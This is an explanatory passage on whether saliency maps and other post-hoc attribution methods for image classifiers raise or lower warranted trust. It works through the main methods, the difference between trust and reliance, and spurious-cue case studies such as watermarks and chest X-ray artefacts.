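# Do post-hoc explanations of classifiers, such as saliency maps, increase or decrease warranted trust?

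## What is a post-hoc explanation, and when is trust in a classifier warranted?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network, an image classifier, on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Its output was therefore "electric guitar", which is wrong, and no one can tell from the three probabilities why it made this mistake.

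Inception is a deep neural network: a long chain of arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with millions of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts those settings until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples, and no programmer ever writes a rule for guitars. An engineer can read off every setting and still not know what in the photograph led to "electric guitar", which is why people call deep networks opaque, or "black boxes". (Size matters here as much as the type of model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a plain weighted sum also defeats its readers once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.)

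One way around opacity is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree. The tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the questions and answers that led to an output explain it. The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output that comes from a separate procedure and not from the model's own reasoning steps. Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) say in *CX-ToM* that models as simple as trees typically perform worse than deep networks, and that most research on explanation has gone into post-hoc methods.

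The best-known post-hoc explanation for images is the saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by its importance to the output and is usually displayed as a heatmap over the original image. The score for a pixel, region or other input feature is called its attribution. Some methods compute attributions by hiding parts of the image, others by calculating how the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. For the guitar photograph, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues picked out the fretboard as the reason for "electric guitar".

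Because a separate procedure draws the saliency map, the map can misrepresent how the classifier works. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model actually uses. It is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A fretboard is a plausible reason for a network to confuse two kinds of guitar, but it is harder to determine whether that was the network's reason because, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* stresses, there is no ground truth to compare such explanations against. A decision tree avoids this problem because its explanation consists of the steps that produced the output.

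### The hope behind explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) with a hope that drives much of this research, that explanations would let people decide whether to trust a model's predictions. They argue that people will not use a model they do not trust, and that no one should act on a prediction out of blind faith in medicine or counter-terrorism. In their example, a classifier outputs "flu" for a patient, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then use their own knowledge of flu to judge whether to accept the output.

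People must decide whether to deploy a model at all, as well as whether to act on a single prediction. The usual evidence for deploying a model is its accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the developers kept back from training, but this can be very misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. Explanations of individual outputs gave high importance to words like "Posting", which belong to message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, not far above chance, on web pages about the two subjects that the researchers gathered separately.

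"Posting" is an example of a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the class in the collected data but not in the world. In images, the cue might be a watermark, a patch of grass, or the snow behind the wolves in an experiment from the same paper. It can also be an artefact, a trace unrelated to the thing pictured that the sensor, the processing or the staff left in the image. Besides using explanations, researchers can look for such cues with a masking test, in which they hide part of the input, such as the target or the background, and measure how accuracy changes.

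Ribeiro and colleagues make their hope conditional on the explanations being faithful and intelligible, but it conflates two aims. One is to help people tell good outputs from bad. The other is to get people to accept outputs, and here they cite a finding that explanations can increase acceptance of film recommendations. The guitar photograph shows how these aims can conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that seeing the fretboard highlighted increases trust in the classifier, even though the top class is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. They may well be right about the classifier as a whole, but a user who extends the extra trust to this prediction accepts an error.

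### Trust, reliance and warrant

Researchers have often used the word "trust" for both an attitude and the act of accepting an output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), compare two experiments meant to study trust. One counted how often people went along with the model's prediction, and the other used a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues would keep "trust" for the attitude. They follow the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who define it as the expectation that an agent will help a person towards their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's act of accepting or overriding the output.

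Trust and reliance are only loosely linked. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on any of them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

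Overreliance is accepting a classifier's wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting its correct ones. The same person can make both mistakes with the same classifier in one afternoon.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the account of trust that matters most for explanations. In this account, the question of trust arises only when something bad could come of a model's output. A person trusts a model to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract, in a particular context. Examples of contracts are being correct on images like those in the training set and not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it.

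Trust as described so far doesn't depend on trustworthiness, so people can trust a bad model or distrust a good one. On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by changing the model's ability to keep the contract and checking whether the person's trust rises or falls with it.

The paper's example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polish and accuracy often do go together, since a well-funded project can afford both. But if the interface is what causes the trust, someone could wreck the model's predictions behind the screen and the user would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted, and it stays unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. (In that case the user is lucky and nothing goes wrong.)

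If a classifier's heatmaps look equally sensible when it is right and when it is wrong, then trust based on them is no more warranted than trust based on the interface.

In principle, explanations can do better than that. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a two-class model that is right only half the time. Suppose its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation reveals that the model scores credit much more reliably for some groups of applicants than for others. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but a user can now anticipate where its output is likely to be correct and trust it there.

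An explanation of a model's reasoning produces warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A saliency map that is plausible but not faithful appears to show this match without giving the user that understanding. A layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning looks like in an expert task can't gain this kind of warranted trust even from a simple decision tree. They can still have warranted trust based on the model's behaviour in a well-designed evaluation, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

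Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's failings cause it, and an explanation succeeds when it leads people to distrust a bad classifier.

The causal test shows whether trust changes when quality changes, but not whether the level of trust is right. A person's trust can rise and fall with quality and still be much too high throughout. Checking the level requires looking at the decisions.

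### Why a questionnaire cannot settle it

Most studies have not tested whether trust is warranted. According to Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, participants typically see a model with an explanation and then fill in a trust scale, and the researchers count a higher score as a success. People rate each statement on the scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reproduces one scale that includes "This explanation is reliable" and "I can trust this explanation", which are about the explanation rather than the model.

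Miller, who is also a co-author of the formal account of warranted trust, has two complaints about this. The more basic one is that the researchers usually have no idea how much trust the model deserves. Take the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), in which people made loan decisions with AI support. The mean trust rating was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with a contextual one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Is that good news? If the system was reliable and people had been too wary of it, yes. If it was unreliable, the interactive explanation did the most damage. The averages look the same either way. (This study did have people work with more than one system, and it reports that experts' trust was calibrated across them while novices responded most to the mere presence of an explanation. The novices' response is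 the worrying one.)

Miller also complains that people's ratings may not match their behaviour. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found such mismatches in several studies.

His remedy is to deliberately vary how trustworthy the model is, for instance by adding random noise to a classifier so that it performs worse. Participants then do a task with a measurable result, where they have something to lose and a real choice about whether to rely on the model. In one design, each participant gets to know a better and a worse system along with their explanations, then picks one of them for each new task without seeing its answer. If the explanations help, people should pick the better system more often. Jacovi and colleagues propose a simpler version, which is to measure trust, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates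 how much of the trust is warranted.

### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

Observing users' behaviour is better than relying on questionnaires, but an acceptance rate alone is nearly as ambiguous as a questionnaire score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI system that is right 66.7% of the time and a user who accepts 66.7% of its recommendations. At that same acceptance rate, every final decision is correct if the user overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, but only 33.3% are correct if the user overrides only right ones.

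So researchers need two rates, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. Akula and colleagues measure the share of correctly classified images on which people expected the classifier to be right, and the share of misclassified images on which people expected it to fail.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if a person already had the same answer in mind, accepting the output does not show whether they relied on it. Many experiments therefore collect the person's own answer before showing the output. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

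An invented example shows how misleading the totals can be. A classifier produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct. A person sees each output and either accepts it or decides alone. When deciding alone, the person is right 70% of the time and may reach the same answer as the classifier. In case A, there is no explanation. In case B, every output comes with a plausible saliency map. In case C, the maps look different when the classifier is wrong, which helps the person tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

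| Case | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Total acceptances | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no explanation | 80% (64 of 80) | 50% (10 of 20) | 74 | 82.2 |
| B: map always looks plausible | 95% (76 of 80) | 90% (18 of 20) | 94 | 80.2 |
| C: map separates good from bad | 90% (72 of 80) | 20% (4 of 20) | 76 | 88.8 |

In case A, the person accepts 64 right outputs and decides 26 cases alone with 70% accuracy, which gives 64 + 18.2 = 82.2 correct decisions. The other rows are calculated the same way. Compared with deciding alone, accepting a right output gains 0.3 of a correct decision on average, and accepting a wrong one loses 0.7. With the map in case B, the person accepts 12 more right outputs (a gain of 3.6) and 8 more wrong ones (a loss of 5.6). The person therefore makes 2 fewer correct decisions than with no explanation, and barely more than the classifier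 alone.

Measured by the acceptance rate, trust rises by far the most in case B, where the decisions get worse. A questionnaire would probably show the same, since the person in case B accepts nearly everything. The map in case C leads to 6.6 more correct decisions but hardly changes the acceptance rate.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) mentions two simple signs of excessive reliance: people accept outputs more often than the system is right, or they accept wrong outputs more often than right ones. Case B shows the first sign, since people accept 94 outputs and the classifier gets 80 right. Case A shows neither sign, even though people accept half of the classifier's mistakes.

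How bad case B is depends on how accurate the person is alone. If they are right only 60% of the time, A and B both give 79.6 correct decisions. If they are right less often than that, the map that always looks plausible improves the results, because it gets them to defer to a classifier that is more accurate than they are. Case C still gives better results than both.

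## How is a saliency map computed, and what does it claim?

Every saliency map starts from a trained classifier, an image and a class. Here x is the image, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and f(x) is the classifier's score for the class, usually the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the attributions, and these methods don't all use the same definition of "important".

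### Following the gradient

If a classifier were a plain weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, anyone could read the importance of each pixel from its weight. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any given image it behaves almost like one, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the weights of this local approximation into a saliency map. The weight of pixel i is the gradient of the class score:

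wᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass through the layers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values (red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three gradients, ignoring sign. So a pixel is bright in the map if a small change to it would move the score a lot, up or down.

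The gradient map has the same resolution as the image, and the method has almost no settings to choose. But the map tends to be speckled, because the gradient varies a lot between nearly identical images. *Saliency Maps* describes a common remedy called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to about 50 copies of the image and averages their maps.

Fine-grained gradient maps may also depend very little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied one refined version of the gradient method to a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were nearly identical. Such a map does little to explain why the network gave a high score to "boxer" in particular.

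Grad-CAM, their alternative, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Image classifiers are typically convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a certain learned pattern is present at each place in the image. In the last convolutional layer the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves the rough layout of the picture. Write Aₖ for feature map number k. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient over its cells:

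aₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU(a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + a₃A₃ + …)

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Bright areas contain patterns whose effect, averaged over the whole grid, is to raise the score of the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals, and with them the evidence against the class, because without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

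Grad-CAM separates the dog from the cat well, but its map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell would cover 16 × 16 pixels. The map can locate the cat without showing whether its stripes led the network to choose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. The user also has to choose a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, and found that, in one network, maps from earlier layers were much worse at telling classes apart.

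### Comparing the image with a baseline

A gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the image, which can be a poor guide to what made the score high. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input x. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark the only input as irrelevant.

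Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline x′, an image meant to contain no information. For photographs this is usually a black image. The method fades from the baseline to the image in small steps, computes the gradient at every step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the amount that the pixel changed along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

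α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the example with one input and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from a small numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring this error below 5%.

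An Integrated Gradients map has the resolution of the image, like a plain gradient map, but it divides up the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and for a comparison image, called the baseline. The map therefore depends on the choice of baseline, even when it is calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) demonstrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the score f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the second input the full 1, because only that input has changed.

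The choice of baseline also visibly affects saliency maps of images. Because each attribution includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero against a black baseline, even if the classifier recognises a breed of dog by its black coat. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that an image of random noise would also signal the absence of objects, but remark that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which would make the maps more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the classifier.

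Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) chose Integrated Gradients by reasoning from axioms because they could think of no experiment that would separate the faults of a map from the faults of the classifier. One axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, and another requires that an input the function ignores gets zero. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that only Integrated Gradients fits the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. These results give the method a respectable basis, but they cover methods that take a baseline as given, so someone still has to choose the baseline.

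Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also divides up a score but does so by working backwards through the network's own connections. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and its connection to unit k has weight wᵢₖ, then it receives this share of the relevance Rₖ:

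share of i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum of the contributions of all units that feed k)

Suppose a unit has relevance 0.6 and two units feed it with contributions of 3 and 1. Those two units receive relevance of 0.45 and 0.15. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the shares are 0.9 and −0.3, since the second unit lowered the result. The shares add up to 0.6 in both cases, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. The map has a value for every pixel, positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it.

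The relevance propagation formula becomes unstable when the contributions cancel and the denominator approaches zero, so practitioners modify it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* adds a constant to the denominator in the last layer and uses a different rule in the convolutional layers. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and note that several solutions with different results can satisfy them. The maps also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that compute the same function and showed that relevance propagation attributes their outputs differently.

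### Hiding parts of the image

Gradients and relevance propagation need access to the inside of the network. Anyone who can run the classifier can use occlusion instead, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied to find out which parts of a scene mattered for classification. They covered a portion of the image, ran the classifier again and observed the change in its output. The attribution of region i is the drop in the score:

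importance of i = f(x) − f(x with region i hidden)

Moving the cover across the image gives a full map. The person making the map decides how large the cover is, how far it moves each time and what replaces the pixels it hides. A small cover gives a finer picture but requires more runs of the classifier and may hide too little to affect the output. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlights very similar areas with a tiny fraction of the computation.

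Occlusion seems to measure just what a user would want to know, namely whether the output depends on the region. The difficulty is that nobody can delete part of a photograph. Something has to take its place, and an image with a black square in it is unlike anything the network saw in training. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan in which a classifier had correctly detected a tumour. The output flipped to "healthy" although the tumour was still in plain view. Across many scans, black patches pushed the outputs towards "healthy", so part of the drop in the "tumour" score comes from the patches and not from what they cover. Filling the gaps with average colours or with realistic scenery from a second model can help, but each filling brings artefacts of its own. (Sridhar and colleagues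 leave the black patches in place and correct the classifier's scores afterwards, which improved the explanations in their tests.)

Occlusion could mislead even if there were a perfect way to hide a region. Suppose a photograph consists of two regions, a dog and the grass behind it. The score for "dog" is 0 when both regions are hidden, 0.9 when either one is visible alone, and 0.95 when both are visible. Hiding either region lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.9, so occlusion gives each an importance of 0.05. Both look nearly irrelevant, even though the score falls to 0 when both are hidden. Hiding the regions one at a time doesn't reveal that they are redundant, because the region that stays visible keeps the score high.

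LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides several regions at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. Then it makes many copies of the image with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. To these scores it fits a weighted sum,

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fitted weights w₁ to wₙ are the attributions. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, since LIME aims to describe the classifier only in the neighbourhood of this image. Formally, it looks for the weights that minimise

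Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. To keep the result readable, LIME limits the number of superpixels with a non-zero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten for the guitar photograph, and an explanation of one Inception output took them around ten minutes.

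The map can be no finer than the superpixels. LIME also requires choosing how to draw the superpixels, what to put in their place, how many copies to make, how many superpixels to keep, and a value for σ. Since LIME picks the copies at random, a second run can give somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

The dog on the grass shows how much σ can change the scores. That image has only four versions, so LIME can use them all. If the full image has weight 1, the versions with one region hidden have 0.5, and the version with both hidden has 0.25, the best fit gives the dog and the grass 0.33 each. If the weights fall faster, from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, each region gets only 0.13. If all four versions have equal weight, each region gets 0.475.

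### Sharing out the score

0.475 is also the Shapley value of each region, a measure the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the regions are the players and the score is the payoff. To compute the value, we start with everything hidden, reveal the regions one at a time, and credit each with the change in the score when it appears. Whichever of the dog and the grass appears first gets 0.9, and the other gets the remaining 0.05. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, which here is (0.9 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475 for each region.

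With n regions the formula is

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of regions that doesn't include region i. Here s is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i in a random order. Shapley values always add up to the score of the full image minus the score with everything hidden, a difference of 0.95 in this case.

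An exact calculation needs the score for all 2ⁿ combinations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. An image has far more pixels than that, so researchers either approximate or work with a few large regions, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does for radar images. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known approximations under the name SHAP. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights in the fit. Copies with nearly everything visible or nearly everything hidden count the most, and the fitted sum must match the score exactly for the full image and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fit returns the Shapley values if it uses these weights and includes all combinations.

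"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that Shapley values are the only way to write a score as a sum of attributions that has three properties the paper calls desirable: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights were chosen by rule of thumb and can violate the first or third property.

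The proof establishes how to share out the scores v(S), but not how to define them. The network needs a value for every pixel, so scoring an image in which "only the dog is visible" requires filling in the hidden pixels. SHAP defines the score as an average over what the hidden pixels could have been, given the visible ones. This average is hard to compute, so in practice SHAP often fills in the hidden pixels as if they were independent of the visible ones, which can put the dog against an implausible background. SHAP therefore still requires a choice like that of a baseline, and it has the same problem as the black patches.

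### Two correct maps of one classifier

Occlusion gives the dog and the grass 0.05 each, and the Shapley value gives them 0.475 each. Both calculations are correct for the same classifier and image. On a common colour scale, the occlusion map would be almost blank and the Shapley map would be bright all over. But software often rescales each map to its own brightest point, which would make the two look identical, even though the regions are nearly irrelevant by one measure and account for the entire score by the other.

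Occlusion and the Shapley value can also rank regions differently, and rescaling cannot hide that disagreement. The invented photograph could also contain a leash that raises the score by 0.1 whatever else is visible. (Raw scores can exceed 1.) Both methods would give the leash 0.1, but occlusion would rank it first because the dog and the grass get 0.05 each, while the Shapley value would rank it last because they get 0.475 each.

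Occlusion measures how much the score would fall if a region were removed and everything else stayed, while the Shapley value measures a region's average contribution as the image is built up from nothing. A user who doesn't know this difference may take an occlusion value of 0.05 to mean that the grass plays no role, or a Shapley value of 0.475 to mean that the score would halve without the dog, when in fact it would fall by 0.05. A user deciding whether to trust the classifier most needs to know that it gives a patch of empty grass a "dog" score of 0.9. This is plain from the four original scores, but neither map contains it.

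Integrated Gradients can also differ from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues take a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, then raise one input from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients credits only the input that ends at 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

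Such disagreements are common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network correctly classified a photograph of a greyhound behind a book. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book.

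Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, since the methods rest on different assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a map should state the assumptions behind it. This seems right about how the methods are defined, but different assumptions don't explain every odd map. A method can also fail to track the network at all, which researchers can test by experiment.

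### What no map states

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered, but not what about them mattered. If the dog's head is bright on the map, the network may have responded to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that output, because the tone covers the whole picture. A list of separate attributions also does not show how regions work together, as the dog and the grass do. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

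A map also doesn't show whether the output is right. All of these methods will produce a map for any class the user names, including wrong ones. *Saliency Maps* includes an image of an octopus on the sea floor that a network classified as an eel with 70% probability. SmoothGrad's map for "eel" mostly highlights the octopus, so a user who checks only whether the map highlights the animal would find nothing wrong.

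Finally, each map explains the classifier's output for a single image. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter a lot for one input but little for the model as a whole, or the reverse. So even if a map highlights the dog in one photograph, the classifier may still rely on the grass in the next, or fail to recognise the dog on a beach.

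## What does it mean when a saliency map highlights the background or a sensor artefact?

Suppose a saliency map for the class "horse" is brightest on a photographer's watermark. If the map is faithful, the classifier relies on the watermark, which is a spurious cue, and will tend to fail on horses without watermarks. Anyone who trusts the classifier less after seeing the map is then right to do so.

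But the map may be unfaithful. Attribution methods can highlight a region for reasons that have little to do with what the classifier learned, and a user who rejects the classifier in that case would be blaming it for a fault in the map.

The classifier may also use the background for a good reason. For example, if noise covers the whole image, a network can measure the noise in the background and use that measurement to cancel the noise on the object.

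Any of these causes can produce the same map, so telling them apart requires a test that doesn't depend on the map. Researchers usually alter the highlighted region or test the classifier on images where the suspected cue is no longer correlated with the class.

### The watermark behind "horse"

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine a classifier that recognised horses, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the watermark was unevenly distributed across the classes, so it carried information about the right answer. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) calls this an instance of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to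 subtle cues.

Clark and colleagues recreated the situation with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs, to control the cue. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a network gives a higher "dog" score to a random dog picture than to a random cat picture. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

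The networks reached an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks. Their AUC fell to 0.86 on pictures without watermarks, and to 0.79 when half the cats and half the dogs had a watermark. The second drop was larger because a watermark on a cat pushes the output towards "dog". Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 0.89 on all three sets, so the pictures in the last two sets were no harder to classify.

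This drop shows, without any saliency map, that the classifier relies on the watermark. The maps could not have shown this, because they also highlighted the watermark for networks trained on images without watermarks, even with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used. A map that highlights the watermark on a horse photograph is therefore a good reason to run a test like this one, but isn't enough to establish reliance on its own.

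### Chest X-rays without lungs

Chest X-rays contain many possible cues of this kind. Hospital staff place a letter beside the patient to mark left or right, and tubes and pacemakers show up clearly. If the sick and healthy patients in a dataset come from different hospitals, a classifier could separate the classes by the style of the letter alone.

DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some of these networks relied on letters on the images and on the patient's position, as Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) recount in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* The evidence came from saliency maps and from a generative adversarial network, which transforms an image to bring out the features that separate the classes. The generative network doesn't compute attributions, so it is a useful check on the maps. But its results are also post-hoc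 explanations, so they and the maps could both be wrong.

Removing the lungs from the X-rays is a more direct test, since a network that relies on signs of lung disease should then fail. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers could still distinguish healthy from unhealthy patients without the lungs.

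Sourget and colleagues ran a larger test on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They made four masked versions of the collection. Two hide the lungs, one along their outline and one with a rectangle around them. The other two hide everything except the lungs, again by outline or rectangle. They trained networks on the full images and on each masked version to detect five conditions, then tested every network on every version.

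Even the networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, their lowest for any condition. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, reached 0.60. The edges of these X-rays evidently contain information about pneumonia.

The networks trained on full images, which are the ones that matter in practice, did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs for all five conditions. Given only the lungs, cut out along the outline, they performed near or below chance on pneumonia and two other conditions.

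This result suggests that the networks relied on the wrong parts of the image, but it may exaggerate the problem because a pair of lungs on a black background looks very unlike a normal X-ray. Sourget and colleagues compared the full-image network's internal representations of each version, using a similarity score where 1 means identical direction. X-rays without lungs scored 0.90 against the full images, while the cut-out lungs scored 0.76. Performance rose a lot when a rectangle kept some of the surroundings visible. Sourget and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses cues near the lungs, but it may also have performed better simply because the image looked more like a normal X-ray.

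For some conditions, the areas outside the lungs could show real signs of disease. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to diagnose a sample of the X-rays. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions in the images without lungs, one of which was an enlarged heart. This makes it less likely that classification relied on real signs of disease in the background, although a single resident can't rule out signs that doctors don't know about.

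The SHAP maps only partly matched the masking results. For "enlarged heart", some maps highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. A doctor can easily understand that cue, since pacemakers go with heart disease outside the collection too, but a classifier that recognises pacemakers isn't much help with patients whose heart disease hasn't been found yet. Chest drains are a similar cue for a collapsed lung, because doctors insert them to treat it. On X-rays without lungs, the maps highlighted spots at the edge of the image, which the researchers couldn't explain. Sourget and colleagues add that a map of one image may miss a cue that affects every image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

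They also tested the networks on X-rays from another collection. The networks trained on images without lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they had learned quirks of PadChest. But the networks trained on lungs alone did hardly better, at 0.51 to 0.67, and those trained on full images did best on most conditions. X-rays from a new hospital differ in more than the spurious cues, so a drop in performance there isn't enough to show what the network had been using.

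### The right region and the wrong feature

A saliency map that highlights the correct region does not show that the classifier uses the right feature of that region. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and how much of it is taken up by a hollow called the cup. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease.

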